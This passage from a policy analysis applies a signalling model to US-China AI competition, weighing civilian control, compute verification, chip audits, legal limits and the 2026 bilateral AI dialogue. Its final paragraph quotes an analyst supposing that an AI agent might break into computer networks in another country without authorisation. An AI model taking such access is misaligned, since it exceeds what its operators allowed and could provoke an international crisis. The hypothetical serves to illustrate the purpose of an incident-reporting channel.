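3. If the rival has not attacked, the leading state gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

Both sides lose the same amount in a war. The rival loses more if it is dominated, so it would attack if it were certain that it faced domination. Without war or domination, both sides score zero, apart from any loss from the signal itself. Patell and Guest solve the game with symbols, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 20 in a war, the rival loses 100 if it is dominated, and an aggressive state gains 60 from dominating it.

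A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. If incurring it would persuade the rival not to attack, a restrained state would accept a cost of up to 20, which is what it would lose in the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 60 from domination. An aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing about the state's aims. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since they come due later but do not depend on how the state behaves.

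This reverses the usual logic of costly signals, in which a determined state in an ordinary crisis has more reason than a bluffing one to send them. Here, a dishonest state has more to gain than an honest one if its rival believes the signal.

Tying hands can work because a state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 60 here. With a penalty of 50, an aggressive state would still come out 10 ahead and would choose to dominate. If the penalty is large enough, both aggressive and peaceful states would make the promise, because keeping it carries no penalty and prevents a war. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of state it faced, but it would no longer need to. The same threshold applies to reducible costs, where the state pays in advance and recovers the money by behaving well.

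Patell and Guest find one exception, in which a promise reveals a state's aims. An aggressive state might fear that if it left its advantage unused, its rival would catch up. If that fear were strong enough, the state would rather fight at once than accept a binding promise, and its refusal would show that it was aggressive. With the figures above, the fear would have to be worth at least 20 and the penalty at least 80.

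### Shifting power and changing leaders

A penalty this large is hard to create. Patell and Guest expect the usual ones, such as angry voters and a damaged reputation, to be too small. Other governments normally respond to a broken promise by cooperating less with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Financial penalties could also fail, because a sum that looks vast today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. A country that could have prospered peacefully would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to deter it.

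A government's aims can also change after making a promise, because of an election or because its leaders grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, the rival should hold back only if the chance of such a change is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated, a ratio of 20% here. If a peaceful government had a 5% chance each year of giving way to one that stayed hostile, the cumulative risk would pass 20% in the fifth year.

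This calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would use its advantage. But a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter a peaceful one that later became aggressive. A change of leader is therefore most dangerous when the rival's confidence depends on the people in office, or when the penalty is too small to deter their successors.

### Civilian control in the model

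Patell and Guest do not propose civilian ownership as a measure of restraint, but extending their model to it is useful because different parts of civilian control impose different kinds of cost.

If a government believes a state project would be faster, it gives up some speed every year it leaves AI to companies. It bears this installment cost whether or not it later turns aggressive, so under the model an aggressive state would bear it too.

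In the model, however, both kinds of state lose the same amount by choosing civilian control, while in practice an aggressive state may value speed more. Suppose that leaving AI to companies cuts the chance of a decisive advantage from 50% to 30%. An aggressive state's expected gain from domination then falls from 30 to 18, a loss that a restrained state does not suffer. The aggressive state would still accept this loss of 12 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20, so it leaves AI to companies just as a restrained state does, and the rival learns nothing about its aims. But the rival is safer, because a decisive advantage has become less likely.

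A law that forbade the government to requisition AI companies or their models would discourage it from doing so, because breaking the law would bring lawsuits, resignations and perhaps defeat at the next election. But if these amounted to a penalty of 10 and the government expected to gain 60, it would break the law anyway.

Inspection comes closer to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of domination. Inspectors who could see every large computing site could warn the rival of a secret project before it was finished, though they would not physically prevent it. Expelling the inspectors would give the rival much the same warning.

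### When the signal changes the outcome

In the model, the decisive advantage is certain to arrive. A real rival would doubt this, so to estimate its risk of being dominated, it would have to multiply the chance that the other state gains the advantage by the chance that the state has hostile aims. If war means a loss of 20 and domination a loss of 100, the rival attacks when it puts that risk above 20%. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, in which the rival initially saw a 50% chance that the other state sought dominance.

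| What the rival sees | Its belief that the other state seeks dominance | It holds back while the chance of a decisive advantage is at most |
|---|---|---|
| A nationalised programme | 75% | 27% |
| A refusal of inspection | 69% | 29% |
| No signal | 50% | 40% |
| Civilian control | 44% | 46% |
| An inspected civilian programme | 14% | 100% |

Civilian control alone changes the rival's decision only if the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage between 40% and about 46%. Below that range the rival would hold back even without the signal, and above it the rival attacks despite the signal. If the programme is inspected, the rival always holds back, because the risk of domination is at most 14%. A more suspicious rival, which initially put the chance of hostile intent at 80%, would still attack an inspected programme if it put the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%.

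Civilian control could reassure a rival more by slowing progress than by signaling peaceful intent. If leaving AI to companies cut the state's chance of a decisive advantage from 50% to 30%, a rival that saw a 50% chance of hostile aims would see the risk of domination fall from 25% to 15%, and would no longer attack. If companies are faster than the state, civilian control raises that risk instead.

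The results also depend heavily on how much the rival expects to lose by attacking. If it feared nuclear retaliation and put its losses from war at 50, a 50% belief in hostile aims would never make it attack, so it would not need a signal. Covert sabotage might bring losses of only 5. The rival would then refrain from sabotage only while the chance of a decisive advantage was at most 10%, or about 11% under civilian control and 35% with an inspected programme. These figures assume that an attack always succeeds. If a war with losses of 20 had only a 50% chance of ending the threat, the rival would attack only when it put the risk above 40%.

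Patell and Guest point out that a rival may also expect any decisive advantage to be temporary. Reassurance would then only need to last until the rival caught up.

### Ruling out a hidden programme

Civilian control rests on three claims: the state has no hidden programme, the visible companies do no military work, and the state could not quickly make them do it. If a rival is 80% confident in each claim, it is only 51% confident in all three together. Raising its confidence in one claim to 95% increases that total to only 61%, while raising its confidence in every claim to 95% increases it to 86%. A government would therefore need to take several measures at once.

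A state could account for its biggest computing sites to show that it has no large hidden programme. Daley gives a demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if something seemed wrong.

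Belfield describes a less revealing check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Chips are also easier to track than many nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

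These audits would begin as national regulation, so they would help the US government monitor American companies but would not show China what the US government itself was doing. Belfield therefore proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor national systems and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

The drawback of monitoring is that it can leak information. Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a state worried about spying restricts what monitors can see, and the other side, still uncertain, demands more access. He wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what monitors have collected. Researchers have reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that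 their methods would work against a hostile state.

Politicians would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which most needed inspection. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

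Accounting for large sites would not reveal a small secret programme that adapted a company's finished model. Limits on official secrecy might help. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs, and the secretary can waive normal reporting so that only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees receive certain information. Patell and Guest suggest barring waivers for weapons that AI helps to create. The government could also promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression.

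More oversight would make leaks more likely, which would hurt the state but somewhat reassure its rival. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, and a secret programme is harder to hide when more people must be told about it. But Beijing could not confirm that officials had told Congress everything. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

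### Showing what companies do for the military

No measure can make the second claim believable about the United States, because American frontier developers serve the armed forces. A narrower claim might be both true and reassuring, for example that the developers do not help prepare a disarming first strike.

Governments could publish their contracts with frontier developers, including the permitted uses and the money actually spent. Rivals would then have less need to guess from a headline figure such as a $200 million ceiling. But the contracts could also show rivals which abilities the armed forces lacked, as the PLA's published requests did for American researchers. They would not show how customers used the models on classified networks, and the most worrying agreements would probably remain secret. Disclosure could also increase alarm by revealing more military work than rivals had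 suspected.

Another possibility is to change the models themselves. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The government could limit access to any version without this rule and audit any removal of the rule. However, training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone who holds the weights can easily undo such training. A rival would therefore need evidence about the version in use as well as the original.

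The political obstacle is at least as large. A developer that trained its models to refuse to help with attacks on China's sovereignty could expect even harsher treatment than Anthropic received in its dispute with the Pentagon, unless the government had asked for the change.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that separate military systems from civilian ones. Military systems might carry a verifiable watermark, run on distinct hardware or follow their own safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

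Such standards might take AI out of the arms control "dead zone", but they would probably be expensive, since armed forces buy commercial models partly to avoid developing their own. They also rely on honest labelling, and a hostile state could mark its ordinary military systems but leave its most dangerous one unmarked. If an insider or a spy exposed an unmarked military system, it would at least be a clear violation, whereas no rule forbids such systems today.

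### Making conversion slower

A law against requisition would be the easiest of these measures for a foreign government to check, because statutes are public. Congress could bar the government from using emergency powers to take a developer's models or computing power, or to make the developer retrain a model for the armed forces. The government would then lose a power it might want for defence or to contain a dangerous model.

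However, Congress could repeal the law in a crisis, and the law would have no effect on developers that already help the armed forces willingly. China could hardly send this signal, because its leaders could change the law whenever they liked.

Limits on the use of force might constrain a government more than limits on who owns AI. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Presidents now sometimes begin limited military action without consulting Congress, then report it within 48 hours. The requirement would need careful wording, because an attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill would not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week.

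Belfield's allied public-private project would also make a sudden change of purpose harder, but it would mean shared control and slower decisions in an emergency. Partners could check the project from inside, but China would have to trust what they reported. Belfield places agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects. China would therefore receive formal assurances only when the partnership was already strong enough to frighten it.

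A more radical idea from Patell and Guest would give other countries physical power over American AI. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States would have to keep enough chips there that losing them would outweigh the gain from domination. Even then, it might attack the host at the same time as the rival. Britain or Japan would make a poor host because China would not expect a US ally to destroy American chips on China's behalf. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

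### Restraint without reciprocity

One objection to all these measures is that they give an advantage to a state that does not reciprocate. If the United States opened its data centres and limited its military's use of AI while China did neither, China might learn American secrets, catch up, and then refuse any limits of its own.

Patell and Guest respond to a related objection, that reassuring an adversary concedes too much. They argue that reassurance would serve the United States' own interests, because even a war it was likely to win would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory over the Soviet Union.

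This reply works best for promises about how a state will use its power. A country can renounce domination without slowing its research, and it loses only an option it claims not to want. The objection is much stronger against measures that slow research or expose secrets, such as inspections of computing sites. A government can reduce that danger by taking each step only if the other side takes a matching one, as in Daley's agreement, where both countries declare their training runs. But Daley accepts that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

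A state can also make peace more attractive without proving anything about its intentions. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, discusses rewards such as technology-sharing agreements. If the rival would lose a deal worth 10 by attacking, it would tolerate a 30% risk of domination instead of 20%. With civilian control, it would hold back as long as the chance of a decisive advantage was at most about 69%, up from 46%. But shared technology might also help the rival win the race.

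### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held a first round of dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passages from both announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the subject as the "risks and benefits" of AI and do not mention military use.

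The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and in November he described the aims more fully. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), they include prompt warnings of serious incidents, exchanges about how to test advanced models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

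Trump and Xi discussed military use separately, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders opposed launching any major military operation "without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not specifically mention military decisions.

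Even a written agreement on human involvement would reveal little about intent, because a government seeking dominance could have a human give the order. None of these accounts mentions defence contracts or the ownership of frontier developers. The Chinese and US militaries hold their own talks on crisis communication, most recently in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

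Private assurances are mostly weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a state with hostile plans could give them just as easily. But Patell and Guest think that states can use diplomacy to negotiate commitments that such a state would be less willing to make. Regular meetings can also help when leaders change, because each new government has to renew its assurances.

The incident channel could have a more immediate use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He adds that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. That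 would be much harder if Beijing already regarded the company as part of the US military.
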